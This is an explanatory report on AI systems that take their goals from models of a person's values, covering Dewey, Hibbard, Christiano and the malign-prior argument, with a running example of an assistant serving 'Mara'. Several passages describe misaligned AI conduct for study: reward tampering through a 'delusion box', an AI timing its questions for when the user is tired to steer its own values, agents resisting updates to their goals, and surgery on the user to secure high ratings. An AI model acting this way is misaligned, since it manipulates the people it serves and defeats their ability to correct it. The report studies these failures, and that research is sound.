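# AI systems that take their goals from a model of a person's values, and what happens when the extrapolation is wrong

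## What does it mean for an AI to take its goals from a model of a person?

An AI that makes plans needs a standard for ranking the results of its actions. Programmers usually supply one, such as games won for a chess program or minutes of travel for a route planner. Since about 2001, some researchers have proposed that advanced AI should get its standard from people instead. In the designs this report covers, the AI studies a person and builds a model detailed enough to predict how that person would judge different outcomes. It then bases its goals on those predicted judgments and changes the goals when they differ from the predictions. The fullest versions exist only as equations and philosophical arguments.

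Suppose such an AI pays Mara's bills, books her travel, writes to her landlord and arranges her week. Mara values comfort, friendship and control over her own life. Like most people, she has never worked out how much of one she would give up for more of another.

### Utility functions and expected utility

A utility function gives every possible outcome a number, and the AI tries to bring about the outcome with the highest number it can. Since the AI rarely knows exactly what an action will lead to, it multiplies each possible outcome's number by its probability and adds up the results to get the action's expected utility.

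Suppose an old friend invites Mara to the coast for the weekend, and the AI can either buy her a non-refundable train ticket or leave her at home. Its utility function assigns 1.0 to a weekend with the friend, 0.6 to a quiet weekend at home and 0.1 to a night stranded at a junction. The AI estimates a 20 per cent chance of a missed connection, so buying the ticket has an expected utility of 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.82. This is higher than the 0.6 for staying at home, so the AI buys the ticket. If the quiet weekend had been assigned 0.9, the AI would have kept her at home. The calculation doesn't test whether these numbers match Mara's own values. They account for comfort and friendship but omit her control over her own life, because none of the outcomes specifies whether anyone asked her.

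The case for using numbers at all rests largely on a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, applies it to machines. The theorem concerns an agent choosing among lotteries, which are sets of outcomes with probabilities attached, and it names four conditions:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
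- Transitivity: an agent that likes L at least as much as K, and M at least as much as L, likes M at least as much as K.
- Continuity: if L ranks between K and M, some mixture of K and M is exactly as good as L.
- Independence: mixing the same third lottery into both options, in the same proportion, leaves the preference between them unchanged.

There is a utility function whose expected value ranks the lotteries as the agent does if and only if the agent's preferences meet all four conditions.

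Real people break the consistency rules that a utility function requires. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, cite experiments in which people's choices changed with the wording of the options. Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, objects that a single function runs into difficulty when someone has several independent objectives that do not reduce to one another. Mara may have an exchange rate between friendship and control that she has never noticed, or she may have none, but a utility function will contain one either way.

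### Why not write the values down?

The obvious alternative is to give the AI a list of rules. The best-known example is Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics, which forbid a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm, and rank obedience and self-preservation below that. In one of Asimov's own stories, a criminal gets around the laws by dividing a forbidden act among several robots so that none of them can see its part in the harm. Hibbard adds the example of a police robot that watches a gunman take aim at a victim. The robot must either injure the gunman or let the victim be injured, and the laws forbid both. Hibbard then assigns a number to each combination of dead, wounded and unharmed, which lets the robot compare its options. Shooting scores 0.764 and holding fire scores 0.36, but these scores depend on numbers that someone has to supply.

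Muehlhauser and Helm, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considered what would happen if a machine were given a whole moral theory as its goal. They imagined a genie that has the power to remake the universe and follows instructions literally. If told to maximise pleasure, it would fill the universe with tiny minds that replay one blissful moment. If told to minimise suffering, it would painlessly kill everybody. If told to satisfy human desires, it would rewire people to want nothing except to lie on the ground. They argued that adding prohibitions helps little, because a capable planner would try to get round any rule outside its goals, and a rule within its goals would need a definition of "harm" with no gaps.

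These are thought experiments, and Muehlhauser and Helm concede that they cannot show that every moral theory fails. The results depend heavily on how literally the genie follows its instructions. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares states the underlying assumption that a superintelligent machine will act as programmed, and that the program may be a poor match for its makers' intentions. If so, a machine could understand what people meant and still pursue the formula.

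There is also evidence that people would dictate their values badly. In an experiment that Muehlhauser and Helm describe, psychologists showed men two photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. They then handed each man the photograph he had chosen and asked for his reasons, but sometimes they secretly gave him the other one. Very few of the men noticed, and the rest explained why they preferred a face they had rejected. The result casts doubt on any account Mara might give of why she chose one evening over another, which is the sort of detail a rule-writer would need. It hardly suggests that she is wrong to think she values friendship, since a snap judgment of a stranger's face is very different from a lifelong commitment.

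Hibbard expects that learning human values from data will work better than writing rules for them, as happened with machine translation. Linguists' hand-written rules could never cover all the special cases, and programs that learned from large samples of real translation did better. The analogy is encouraging but incomplete, because there are no agreed correct answers for checking a model of Mara's values the way any bilingual reader can check a translation.

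Explicit rules can work where designers can foresee most of what the system will meet. For example, *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues, 2026) turns values into requirements for a network of medical body sensors and automatically checks them for conflicts before anyone builds the system. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (2025) points out that rules need an exhaustive set of conditions in open-ended settings. A hand-written utility function has to cover the same exceptions, so replacing rules with one saves little work unless the AI can learn the function.

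Researchers on multi-agent systems, in which many programs and people act in a shared environment, use a related but broader term, "value-aware". Montes, Osman and colleagues (2023), in *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents*, call an agent value-aware when it explicitly represents what its values mean in operation. Such an agent doesn't need to contain a model of any person. It might represent equality by the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality, and the paper leaves open where the values come from. *Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2024) lets a value's meaning depend on the setting. Fairness in one mutual-aid group means asking for no more help than you volunteer, while in a group that supports older people it means splitting the volunteers' workload evenly.

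### From what people say to what they would want

Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* gives an everyday example. A friend asks you to fetch orange juice from the refrigerator. You find lemonade but no orange juice, so you bring the lemonade. You have taken your model of your friend's mind, added a fact your friend lacked, and acted on what the better-informed friend would want.

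Missing facts are only one thing a helper can add. Arbital lists two more directions, which it credits to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky: considering more arguments, and understanding oneself better, with perhaps more self-control. Someone bent on revenge against a rival family might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to societies over time. A campaigner against green shoes might drop the cause on seeing how much of it was bitterness towards the people who wear them. (Yudkowsky's proposal to do this for humanity as a whole goes by the name of coherent extrapolated volition.)

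The helper presumes much more in these later cases. A friend who dislikes lemonade can hand back the glass. But suppose Mara, tired after work, tells her AI to turn down the weekend at the coast. The AI predicts that she will regret this after a night's sleep, so it accepts the invitation for her. Even if it is right about the regret, it has made a decision that she wanted to make herself.

"Extrapolation" also has two senses that are easily confused. Idealising a person means working out what they would value if they knew more, thought longer or had more self-control. This can apply even in familiar situations, as when someone craves cake but wishes they didn't. Extending a person's values means applying the values they already have to situations they have never met. *concept extrapolation key posts*, a collection of essays on extending values, gives the extreme example of defining "human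 beings" in terms of quantum fields. It argues that such extensions are worth attempting because training data never cover enough.

For Mara, control over her own life has so far meant choosing her flat and her working hours. If an AI came to predict her so well that it could lay out her options and know which she would pick, would she still be in control? The AI could idealise Mara and predict what she would think after a year of philosophy. Or it could leave her as she is and work out what made the old cases count as control and whether the new one shares it. The two methods may well give different answers. Even choosing a drink for a friend who asked for lemonade takes a little of both, since you consider what your friend would want if they knew what was in the refrigerator, and you also extend their taste for one cold drink to another.

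### The comparison loop

Put together, the designs run in a cycle:

1. The AI observes the person: what Mara does, writes and says, and in what circumstances.
2. It builds the model of the person, which predicts her behaviour and her judgments.
3. From that model it derives a value model, the utility function it will act on.
4. It compares the value model's verdicts on particular outcomes with the verdicts it predicts for Mara, either as she is or as she would be on reflection.
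5. Where they differ, it revises the value model.
6. It acts on the plan with the highest expected utility, observes what follows and starts again.

A value model built from a year of Mara's bookings might weight saved time heavily, and so give a high score to changing her subscriptions without telling her. But the AI's model of Mara predicts that she would be annoyed to find out, so the AI gives silent changes a lower score.

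Both sides of this comparison come from the same model of Mara, so agreement between them is no evidence that the model resembles the real woman. To check that, the AI needs her own reactions. A mismatch does show that the value model lost something when it summarised her. A better-known method doesn't use a model of the person. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) proposes learning a reward function directly from the user's feedback and then training a system to optimise it.

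Designers can put the comparison in any of three places. One is the definition of the goal, which becomes "whatever Mara would endorse", and every value model is an estimate of that. *What is ambitious value learning?* takes this approach, separating the definition of the wanted behaviour from its computation, so the definition may assume infinite computing power or unlimited questions to a human. This approach is useful because the AI's value model can then be wrong about the goal, but a flaw in the definition itself will affect everything the AI does.

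The comparison can also happen whenever the AI judges a plan. The evaluator, the part of the system that scores plans, uses the model of Mara to assess each one. In Hibbard's design, modelled people rate possible futures between 0 and 1, including many that the real people would never think of when writing down their values. This catches mistakes that a fixed formula would miss, but it also means the model has to rate whatever strange futures the search turns up.

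The AI can instead act on one value model for a while and make the comparison when it updates. In *value loading*, Dewey describes an agent that considers several utility functions, weights each by its probability of being correct, and can treat what its programmers say as evidence. Suppose Mara's AI gives equal probability to a utility function that puts comfort first and one that puts control first. She then cancels a booking it made without asking her. If a control-first Mara would do that 60 per cent of the time and a comfort-first Mara 10 per cent, the odds become six to one in favour of the control-first function, giving it a weight of about 0.86.

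An AI that maximises its current model of a person's values may try to prevent an update to that model if it finds that the update would lower its score under the current one. Armstrong (2015) analyses this problem in *Motivated Value Selection*. Hibbard proposes writing the updates into the agent's definition, so that they happen whether or not the current utility function favours them.

### Where error can enter

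Misspecification is any difference between the value model and what the person does or would value. It can begin with the data. Mara's AI sees her messages and payments but not the friend who knocks on her door, so it may model her as more solitary than she is. The AI can also misread the world around her. Hibbard gives the example of an agent that has the harmless goal of drying its hair but mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots itself in the head.

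Even with complete data, an AI system would need a theory of how values show in behaviour. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* represents an agent by two functions, one for how likely the agent thinks things are and one for how desirable it finds them. An observer can't see either function, so if Mara always buys the cheapest ticket, she may be thrifty, or she may not know that the flexible fare costs only a little more. Some standard theories may also be wrong. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) criticises inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour, for conflating reward with value in human psychology.

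Idealising Mara's values requires choices that observing her can't settle. Muehlhauser and Helm, who favour the approach, ask which procedure to use and why, and how well human values would survive an imperfect one. A procedure that gives "more self-control" to Mara's cautious side will produce a different woman from one that strengthens her sociable side. Even if the AI has her present values right, it can extend them wrongly. If it learned the idea of comfort from warm rooms and good chairs, it might extend that idea to a drug that keeps her placid all day.

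The last source of error is optimisation, which compounds the errors left by the other four. The AI searches a vast number of plans for the one with the highest score, so a plan that the value model overrates is more likely to be chosen. This is an example of Goodhart's law, under which a measure that tracks a goal in ordinary conditions tends to stop tracking it when optimised hard.

These errors can look the same from outside. If the AI sends Mara to a spa alone on the weekend she would have spent with her friend, any of the five could be the cause. But they need different fixes. More observation would help if the AI had missed the friend's visits, but it might only make the AI more confident if it had the wrong theory of what her behaviour reveals.

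## How can a model of a person supply a utility function?

Dewey, Hibbard and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, have each written parts of the comparison loop as equations. To do so, they had to decide exactly where the model of the person enters the calculation, and each chose a different place.

### Weighing candidate utility functions

Dewey proposed the value learner in 2011. Hibbard (2012) counts it among three papers at the 2011 conference on artificial general intelligence that used the mathematics of rational agents to study how an AI might fail its designers. Dewey was dissatisfied with reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to collect a numerical reward. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) reports Dewey's argument that such an agent will alter its surroundings to get rewards, whether or not it does what its designers intended.

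The value learner has no reward signal to seize. It starts with a pool of candidate utility functions and a rule that gives each one a probability in the light of events. Call a complete record of the agent's actions and observations a history, h. The value of an action a is then

V(a) = Σₕ P(h | past, a) × Σᵤ P(U | h) × U(h)

For a single history, the right-hand sum adds up the scores from every candidate U, each multiplied by the probability that U is the correct function. The left-hand sum then weights each history's total by how likely the action is to lead to that history.

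After Mara cancelled the booking, her AI put a weight of 0.86 on the control-first function and 0.14 on the comfort-first one. Suppose it can now move her dental appointment without asking, which scores 0.3 under the control-first function and 0.9 under the comfort-first one. The weighted average is 0.86 × 0.3 + 0.14 × 0.9, or about 0.38. Asking her first scores 0.8 and 0.6, for a weighted average of about 0.77, so the AI asks.

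Nearly everything that matters for Mara depends on P(U | h), which Dewey does not specify. The formula works with any rule for turning histories into probabilities. One rule might treat her cancelled booking as evidence that she values control, another might treat it as evidence that she is short of money, and a third might ignore the booking and use only what she types. The 0.86 rested on assumptions about how likely each kind of Mara was to cancel. Watching her can refine those assumptions only if the AI already has some way of telling the two kinds apart. The pool of candidate utility functions matters too, because a function outside it can never gain any probability, however well it would have fitted the evidence.

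The history in P(U | h) also includes the AI's own future questions, so the AI can manipulate which function it ends up serving. Suppose the two functions are equally likely. The AI expects to score 0.9 if it ends up serving comfort but only 0.6 if it ends up serving control, because serving control means leaving decisions to Mara. A fair question would reveal which she values, so the expected score from asking one is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.75. But late in the evening, when she is tired, Mara will choose comfort nine times out of ten, whatever she values. If the rule treats that answer as reliable, the expected score from asking late is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.87, so the AI will wait until then to ask.

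This is a case of the motivated value selection that Armstrong analyses. Under a better rule, P(U | h) would allow for the late hour, so her tired answer would carry no information, the odds would stay even, and the AI would gain nothing by waiting. Armstrong's own remedy is an "indifferent" agent. Such an agent receives compensation for whatever it would lose when its values change, so it has no reason to steer the change, but it may also have no reason to stop anyone else from steering it.

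### Scoring the world instead of the sensations

Suppose Mara's AI had the goal of receiving messages in which she says she is pleased. It could write the messages itself. In 2011, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau formalized this kind of cheating with the "delusion box," which lets an agent submit, along with each ordinary action, a small program that rewrites its observations before they reach it.

Their argument about reward-collecting agents rests on simple arithmetic. Let p be the agent's estimate of the probability that the box exists. If it does, using it yields the maximum reward of 1 every time, so the expected reward from trying is at least p. An agent that leaves the box alone earns some average r below 1 if the box exists and at most 1 if it doesn't, so its expected reward is at most r × p + (1 − p). If r is 0.8, trying the box is certain to have the higher expected reward once p passes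 about 0.83, and exploration can push p arbitrarily close to 1.

Ring and Orseau reached the same conclusion about agents that seek a goal defined by their observations. They also reached it about agents that try to predict their next observation, because a program's output is easier to predict than the world. Only an agent that seeks surprising observations did not reliably choose the box. Hibbard accepts the problem but notes that their arguments are not complete proofs.

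His solution is to define utility on the agent's model of the world. He gives the example of his dogs, which are out of sight as he writes. He believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he is content about them because of what he believes. A film of happy dogs would not reassure him if he knew it was a film. In symbols, let q be the agent's learned model of its environment, and let z be one possible history of the hidden states inside that model. Then

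u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u_q(h, z), summed over every z that fits h

If Mara has been silent since yesterday, her AI might assign a probability of 0.9 to a hidden state in which she is resting, with a utility of 1, and 0.1 to one in which she is ill, with a utility of 0.2. The utility of the history so far, h, is then 0.92. The AI could not raise it by forging a message from Mara, because h includes the AI's own actions and its model would attribute the message to the forgery. Hibbard compares an agent of this kind to a man holding a syringe who pictures life as an addict. He rejects the drug because he knows it would make him neglect the health, family and work he cares about now.

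Hibbard tried the idea on two small artificial worlds. In one, three on-off variables run through a fixed cycle, with a 1 per cent chance of a slip at each step, and the agent scores a point when its action matches a variable it cannot see. The agent can work out the hidden variable 99 per cent of the time from unaltered observations, but if it rewrites them it is soon right only half the time, so the best policy is to leave them alone. In the other world, the agent scores 0.875 with unaltered observations and 0.5 if it rewrites them.

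Both agents earn points for guessing correctly, however, so accurate observation directly raises their scores. An AI whose utility depends on Mara's health benefits from observing her only when the information might change what it does. Hibbard also points out that in a world without chance, an agent that had learned a perfect model would have no further use for its observations. He says he is arguing from examples and has no general proof.

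The method also depends on finding the right things in the model. His example is a utility function that equals 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. The agent learns its own model of the world, so the designers cannot know in advance which part will represent John Smith. They have to write a description and hope that it matches one structure in the finished model. If it matches nothing, the agent fails or keeps searching.

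### Asking modelled people to rate futures

The next step is to replace "John Smith is healthy" with something that covers all of a person's values. Hibbard begins with the problem that learning human values requires a powerful AI, which is safe only if it already has those values. To solve this, he divides the work between two agents.

One agent learns a model of people but takes no actions in the world. It looks for the program q that maximises P(h | q) × φ(q), where h is a record of people's lives and conversations. P(h | q) measures how well the program accounts for the record, and φ(q) favours short programs. The conversations come from many surrogate agents, each of which talks with one human and never with the other surrogates, so that none of them can model society as a whole. Hibbard argues that the learner will report its model accurately, because the record is complete before the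 reporting begins and no report can improve the model's fit to it.

The other agent acts, and it gets its utility function by putting questions to the people inside the finished model. It runs the model forward to some possible future and asks the modelled Mara to rate her recent experience between 0 and 1. Since the model involves chance, she may answer differently on different runs, and Hibbard takes the weighted average:

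rating = Σ P(run) × answer ÷ Σ P(run), summed over the runs that end with an answer in time

Suppose she says 0.7 on 60 per cent of runs and 0.5 on 30 per cent, and gives no answer on the rest. The rating is (0.42 + 0.15) ÷ 0.9, or about 0.63.

Hibbard noticed a flaw in this version. The acting agent can raise the rating by changing Mara's life, as intended, but also by changing Mara herself. His illustration shows an AI that performs brain surgery on the person it serves, so that the person rewards it however badly it works. He therefore separates the person who judges from the future being judged. The agent connects two copies of the model, one at the present moment and one at the future moment. The model of present-day Mara explores the future through sight and sound, choosing where to look, and then rates it. Surgery on the later Mara no longer helps, because the rating comes from the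 model of her present self.

The real Mara never has to write down a principle, as she would for a list of rules. Her model judges cases one at a time, and because the designers use it through conversation, they don't need to understand how it reaches its answers. But a rating is still a verbal report, and models of the men who defended a photograph they had rejected would presumably do the same. A brief tour of a future could also leave out whatever is wrong with it, and a powerful planner might find futures that only look good on the tour.

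Hibbard expects to smooth out such inconsistencies by averaging over everyone alive. He opposes using one person's ratings for a very powerful AI, because that would make the person a dictator. Limiting each rating to between 0 and 1 works like one person, one vote, and he applies a curve to the ratings so that the agent gains more by helping the discontented than by pleasing the contented. People who die in a given future count as 0, so the agent cannot improve the average by killing those who are hard to please. He calls the design "collectivist and intrusive" and admits it goes against his political instincts. Averaging removes random noise but not a bias that most people share. For an assistant that serves only Mara, the nearest equivalent would be to question the model of her many times in many moods.

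Hibbard acknowledges that nobody could compute these equations exactly, even with all the resources of the universe, so any real system would use approximations. Still, the construction shows that ratings from modelled people can define a complete utility function without anyone setting the numbers by hand.

### A goal defined by an imagined deliberation

Hibbard's modelled Mara has to answer after a short look, knowing what she knows today, whereas Christiano's design gives the modelled person as long as she needs. Christiano's design is a form of what the philosopher Nick Bostrom named indirect normativity. The reference entry *Indirect normativity* defines this as an attempt to specify an AI's values by reference to something else, such as what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions. Christiano (2012) set out to express this approach mathematically in *A formalization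 of indirect normativity*.

His definition begins with H, a mathematical description of one human brain. The designers would collect a lot of data about the brain and define H as the simplest model that accounts for it. The person H describes then works in an idealised setting, T, which contains a computer with unlimited time and memory. She can use the computer to study, run experiments, and simulate other people for company and help. Whatever she finally decides becomes the AI's goal, U.

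In the simplest account, U is a utility function that H writes down. In Christiano's own version, the process returns a single number, and the AI tries to make that number as high as possible. This can still guide the AI's conduct, because the people inside the process have enough computing power to study worlds like ours and can base the number on what the AI does there.

Christiano did not consider this an adequate solution. He claimed only that, to his knowledge, it was the first precisely specified goal that "does not obviously lead to terrible consequences" if an AI pursues it without restrictions. In *Formalizing value extrapolation*, his summary of the proposal, he advises against running an AI on it and says that its precision should make objections easier to state. He also gives a practical reason for the approach: people who have to build safe AI in a hurry could leave the philosophy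 to someone with more time. (MetaEthical.AI, another formal proposal, would work out values from the structure of the brain model itself.)

### Why the AI never has to run the process

No computer could run a deliberation that has unlimited time and computing power. Christiano answers that the AI only has to reason about how the deliberation would come out. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, an essay critical of the proposal, compares the outcome to the number of primes below 2^(2^100). That number is easy to define and extremely hard to calculate, yet a mathematician can still say a good deal about it.

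People do something similar with each other. Mara has never simulated her friend's brain, but she knows that no amount of reflection would persuade him to have her tortured. If the AI can reason as well as Mara, it can conclude that H would also object to torture, so it can avoid torture long before it knows much else about U. Where it is less sure, it can watch people or ask them.

One participant in the discussion of *Formalizing value extrapolation* challenged this step with a variation. Suppose that the definition contains only a cryptographic hash of the brain data, a short fingerprint from which nobody can feasibly recover the original. Under this definition, the AI must find the data by trying every possibility. The definition still specifies the same H, and people still know that H would object to torture, but the AI can learn nothing about H from the formula. So the AI may not be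 able to make every inference about U that people can.

Christiano thinks the AI could use the models people already have of one another, or simply ask people. The critic doubted that an early system could build a usable model of a human from brain scans, and wondered what it could ask, given that nobody knows how to define "torture" formally. Half of this doubt now seems dated, because language models can easily predict that people object to torture. It is less clear whether a system that optimises a formal definition would connect that knowledge with the H in its equations.

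Another participant feared that an AI that needed better estimates of U might convert everything within reach into computers. The reply was that an AI clever enough to see the advantage of taking over the world should also see that H would want it done without destroying anything. That depends on whether the AI infers this about H early enough, which is also the question in the hash example.

*Indirect decision theory*, also by Christiano, applies the same method to actions. U(w) is how good a person would judge a possible world w to be after idealised reflection, and U′(a) is how good they would judge an action a to be. With U′, the designers don't have to decide in advance how an AI should calculate the consequences of its actions, because the person can decide that during the reflection. The person must now understand an action's consequences, but only as well as the AI does, because consequences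 the AI can't foresee can't affect its choice. For Mara's AI, the question becomes whether she would approve of sending this email, instead of how good a future would be.

### What might go wrong during the deliberation

The person inside the process may change in ways that make her answer unreliable. A commenter asked Christiano to imagine being kidnapped, shut in a box and told to spend the rest of his life on one moral question. After ten years he might be mentally ill, or might give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that someone with unlimited computing power would first create a pleasant place to work and a community to share it with. He conceded that values could change in other ways. For example, H would soon realise that she was in a hypothetical situation and might change her mind about how much hypothetical people matter.

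Other commenters expected H to put off the task indefinitely in such pleasant surroundings, or to slide step by step into a life of pure pleasure. Early choices about the surroundings could shape every later choice, so two runs that began almost identically might end very differently. One commenter thought it far too hard for one person to create a productive society while keeping her own values steady. A mistyped command could also send the computer into an endless loop. Christiano suggested stopping any calculation after, say, a million years of running time, but this limit could not be permanent because H will eventually need calculations of any length.

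*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) identifies an earlier problem in the choice of what to model. Hunger makes people less charitable and less clear-headed, which is a reason to leave it out of H. But someone who has never been hungry may have less sympathy for people who are. The designers also have to choose the person, the surroundings and the length of the deliberation, and the essay argues that each choice could change the result. According to the essay, the proposal replaces the question of right and wrong with the question of how long to run the simulation. Christiano's reply to the worry about length is to let the deliberation continue until it settles. If it does, the exact length stops mattering, but the choice of H might still matter a great deal.

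He is less worried that a small error in the brain model would ruin it. He argues that a slightly faulty simulation of a brain makes bad predictions, so the data rule out faulty models and make the right one easier to identify. This argument works for errors that affect H's behaviour in the recorded situations, but not for an error that appears only after a century in T.

The AI might also influence H, even though no signal passes between them. H can use her computer to simulate the AI and predict what it will do. An AI that knows this can choose its policy with her prediction in mind, much as a country may adopt a policy of retaliation because its rivals will foresee it. Critics worried that the AI could push H towards a goal that is easy to achieve this way. One critic proposed that the process should take no input and never run a copy of the AI. Christiano wanted to let H decide whether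 to simulate the AI, since she could also keep it honest by watching its reasoning. The hope is that she will know enough by then to watch it safely.

H might also be selfish. If her considered values give special weight to herself, she could tell the AI to serve the people inside the simulation and neglect the humans outside. The participant who raised this thought it was a problem for indirect normativity in general, because "me" means someone different when a copy is doing the reasoning.

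### Hostile programs in the universal prior

The most unusual objection concerns the words "simplest model". Christiano's definition relies on the universal prior, also called the Solomonoff prior, which gives every computer program a starting probability that halves with each extra bit of length, so a program ten bits shorter than another starts with 1,024 times the probability. Observations then rule out programs that predict wrongly, and the shortest remaining programs hold most of the probability.

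A year before he published the proposal, Christiano warned in *Hazards for formal specifications* (2011) that the shortest program that reproduces a person's behaviour might not describe the person. If the laws of physics are simple, a program that describes the whole universe and then locates the person in it could be shorter. The definition would then isolate nothing about her in particular. Or the shortest program might describe a much more powerful being that is simulating her.

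In the second case, the program's output can be hostile, as Mark Xu's 2020 essay *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* argues. Some short programs describe entire universes, and some of those universes will contain intelligent beings with their own aims. If these beings want to influence our world, they can simulate it accurately until somebody relies on the prior for an important decision, and then change the simulation. Such a program would match every recording of Mara's brain. It would differ from her only inside T, where her AI has nothing to check it against, and its output there would serve the simulators.

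*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* objects that no computer can calculate the universal prior, so beings inside a computer program cannot use it or simulate anyone who does. Xu's essay refers to "a version of" the prior, which leaves room for approximations that a computer could run. The objection also does little to protect Christiano's definition, because his design assumes that an AI can reason usefully about the output of a process it can never run, and the simulators might reason about the prior in the same way.

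Cole Wyeth had a different reason for doubt. If the evidence leaves open that we live in a simulation whose owners may interfere, a good reasoner should take that possibility seriously, and doing so is not a failure. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, from April 2025, he reports that he has moved somewhat towards Christiano's side. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* suggests that an AI that takes its own existence as given, without asking where it came from, is especially vulnerable to a being in another universe that simulates its surroundings. The AI does not know in advance which of the two universes it is in, so it has to take the simulation seriously.

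Nobody has observed an attack of this kind, and today's AI systems learn by adjusting a large network, not by ranking every possible program by length. The argument is strongest against goals that designers define using the ideal prior itself, as Christiano does with H. A system that learns about Mara by ordinary methods can still settle on a wrong model that fits all its data, even without a hostile universe.

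### Shorter questions and plainer instructions

Some later proposals replace the single endless session of imagined deliberation with many short ones. In Tamsin Leake's question-answer counterfactual interval, a researcher receives a question as a block of data on a computer, works on it for a fixed period such as a day, and saves an answer as another block. The AI's goal refers to what the answer would have been if the question had been different. One answer can lead to a further question for another counterfactual copy of the researcher, so a long inquiry can consist of many ordinary days and doesn't require anyone to stay sane through a thousand years of deliberation. The AI must still find both blocks of data in its model of the world, which requires a prior over possible worlds, so the worry about hostile programs remains.

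Trott's 2024 version is for language models and replaces the equations with a plain English instruction, "do what I would have wanted you to do." This is far easier to try, but the language model has to interpret "would have wanted." Mara might mean what she would have said yesterday or what she would say after a year of thought, and the instruction fits both.

### Could the model itself suffer?

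Hibbard's acting agent questions a modelled Mara about every future it considers. A thorough search would cover an enormous number of futures, including many in which she is ill, bereaved or in pain. If the model is detailed enough to feel any of this, searching for a good life for her could cause a great deal of suffering inside the machine, where the real Mara would never see it. Bostrom calls harm of this kind "mind crime".

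Philosophers have not settled whether a model can feel anything. Some hold that consciousness depends on how a system is organised, so a sufficiently faithful copy of a brain would have experiences whatever it ran on. Others think that it takes a living body. Hibbard argues that physical brains explain minds and that people will eventually build artificial brains with minds like ours, so it is hard for him to dismiss the concern that the models in his own design might feel something. Letting the present Mara judge the future does not avoid this concern, since the agent must still model the future Mara whose life she is shown.

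This is less of a problem for Christiano's proposal, because the AI reasons about H and never has to simulate her. But there is no sharp line between reasoning about a mind in great detail and simulating it. One commenter on *Formalizing value extrapolation* joked that the AI might find it convenient to use real people's minds for the calculation. Another observed that a decent person inside T would refuse to search for Earth by simulating every possible history, because some of those histories would be hellish. A third asked what would happen if simulated people counted as much as everyone else. They would probably outnumber us, so an AI that weighed everyone equally might neglect the people outside the simulation.

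Designers could use cruder models, since predicting that Mara will dislike a 5 a.m. train does not require simulating her neurons. Yudkowsky has proposed a safety test that would clear a program only if it is certainly not a person, but nobody knows how to write one that also clears useful models. But crude models are least reliable for strange futures, which are also where designers would most want to predict accurately what Mara would think.

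### How can a system revise its final goal?

The comparison loop requires the AI to change its value model when it finds a mismatch. But the AI judges that change by its current utility function, so if it now puts comfort first, it will rate a switch to putting control first as a loss. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that AI agents would try to preserve their utility functions for this reason. Hibbard proved that, under some standard assumptions, an agent that can modify its utility function will not do so.

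Dewey's value learner avoids the difficulty because its goal never changes. The goal is the whole formula, including the rule P(U | h), and only the weights on the candidate utility functions change. Giving up comfort-first for control-first is as consistent with that goal as giving up a false belief about train times. Christiano's definition of U is also fixed, while the AI's estimate of U improves.

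Hibbard's agent learns people's current values, but he thinks it would be a catastrophe for AI systems to keep enforcing those values after people have changed theirs, just as few people now would want to live under the prejudices of past centuries. He therefore defines the agent to query a new model of humanity at regular intervals and update its utility function, even though the old function may favour a plan to prevent the update. Hibbard describes this as an inconsistency between the agent's utility function and its definition, and he proposes to remove it with an agent that models itself.

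In *Superintelligence as Superethical* (2017), the philosopher Steve Petersen asks how anyone can reason about a final goal. Practical reasoning ordinarily starts with an end and looks for the means, so it seems to offer no reason to change the end. Yet people do change their ends, as when someone gives up an ambition to run her own firm because she sees that it leaves no room for her friends. Petersen answers that people adjust their goals to fit with one another and with what they believe, and that a superintelligent AI with complex goals to learn would have to do the same. He also argues that such an AI would see no sharp line between one agent's goals and another's, so its reasoning about its own goals could turn out to be ethical.

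But making goals consistent does not determine which of them should change. Mara could also have kept the ambition and seen less of her friends, and her goals would have been just as consistent. An AI that did not sharply distinguish its goals from hers might make them agree by changing hers.

Dewey and Christiano leave such choices to their fixed definitions, which limits the errors their systems can correct. Suppose the rule P(U | h) treats every cheap ticket Mara buys as proof of thrift, although she buys them because the booking site hides the flexible fares. The AI will become more certain that she cares about money above all. If she tells it that the rule is wrong, it will use that same rule to decide how much her complaint counts.

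## Can a person's values be read from their behaviour or their brain?

Dewey's value learner needs a rule that turns evidence about Mara into probabilities for different utility functions, but Dewey did not specify one. The most obvious candidate is inverse reinforcement learning, which starts with a person's behaviour and looks for a reward function that explains it. A reward function scores each action in each situation. If Mara regularly takes the slow coastal train when a faster one costs the same, the AI infers that she values something about the journey.

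An AI that skipped this step and just copied Mara's behaviour would book travel no better than she does, and it would have little evidence of what to choose in a city she had never visited. A reward function can still apply in new places, and the AI may find better ways of satisfying it than Mara would.

The earliest methods looked for a reward function under which the person's behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. That suits someone who never makes mistakes. Most later methods assume that people usually choose the better option but sometimes slip:

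P(action) is proportional to exp(β × value of the action)

The number β measures how reliably the person chooses the best action. When β is zero, she chooses at random, and as β grows, she comes closer to always choosing the best action.

Suppose Mara says she is dieting, but she stops at a café for cake on 20 of 30 evenings on her way home. With β set to 1, odds of two to one mean that cake is worth about 0.69 more to her than going without, because exp(0.69) is about 2. The AI treats the ten evenings without cake as mistakes and starts having cake delivered to her. Her saying she is dieting doesn't automatically correct the AI, because speech is also behaviour, and the AI needs some account of why people say such things to interpret it.

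### Why any behaviour fits any values

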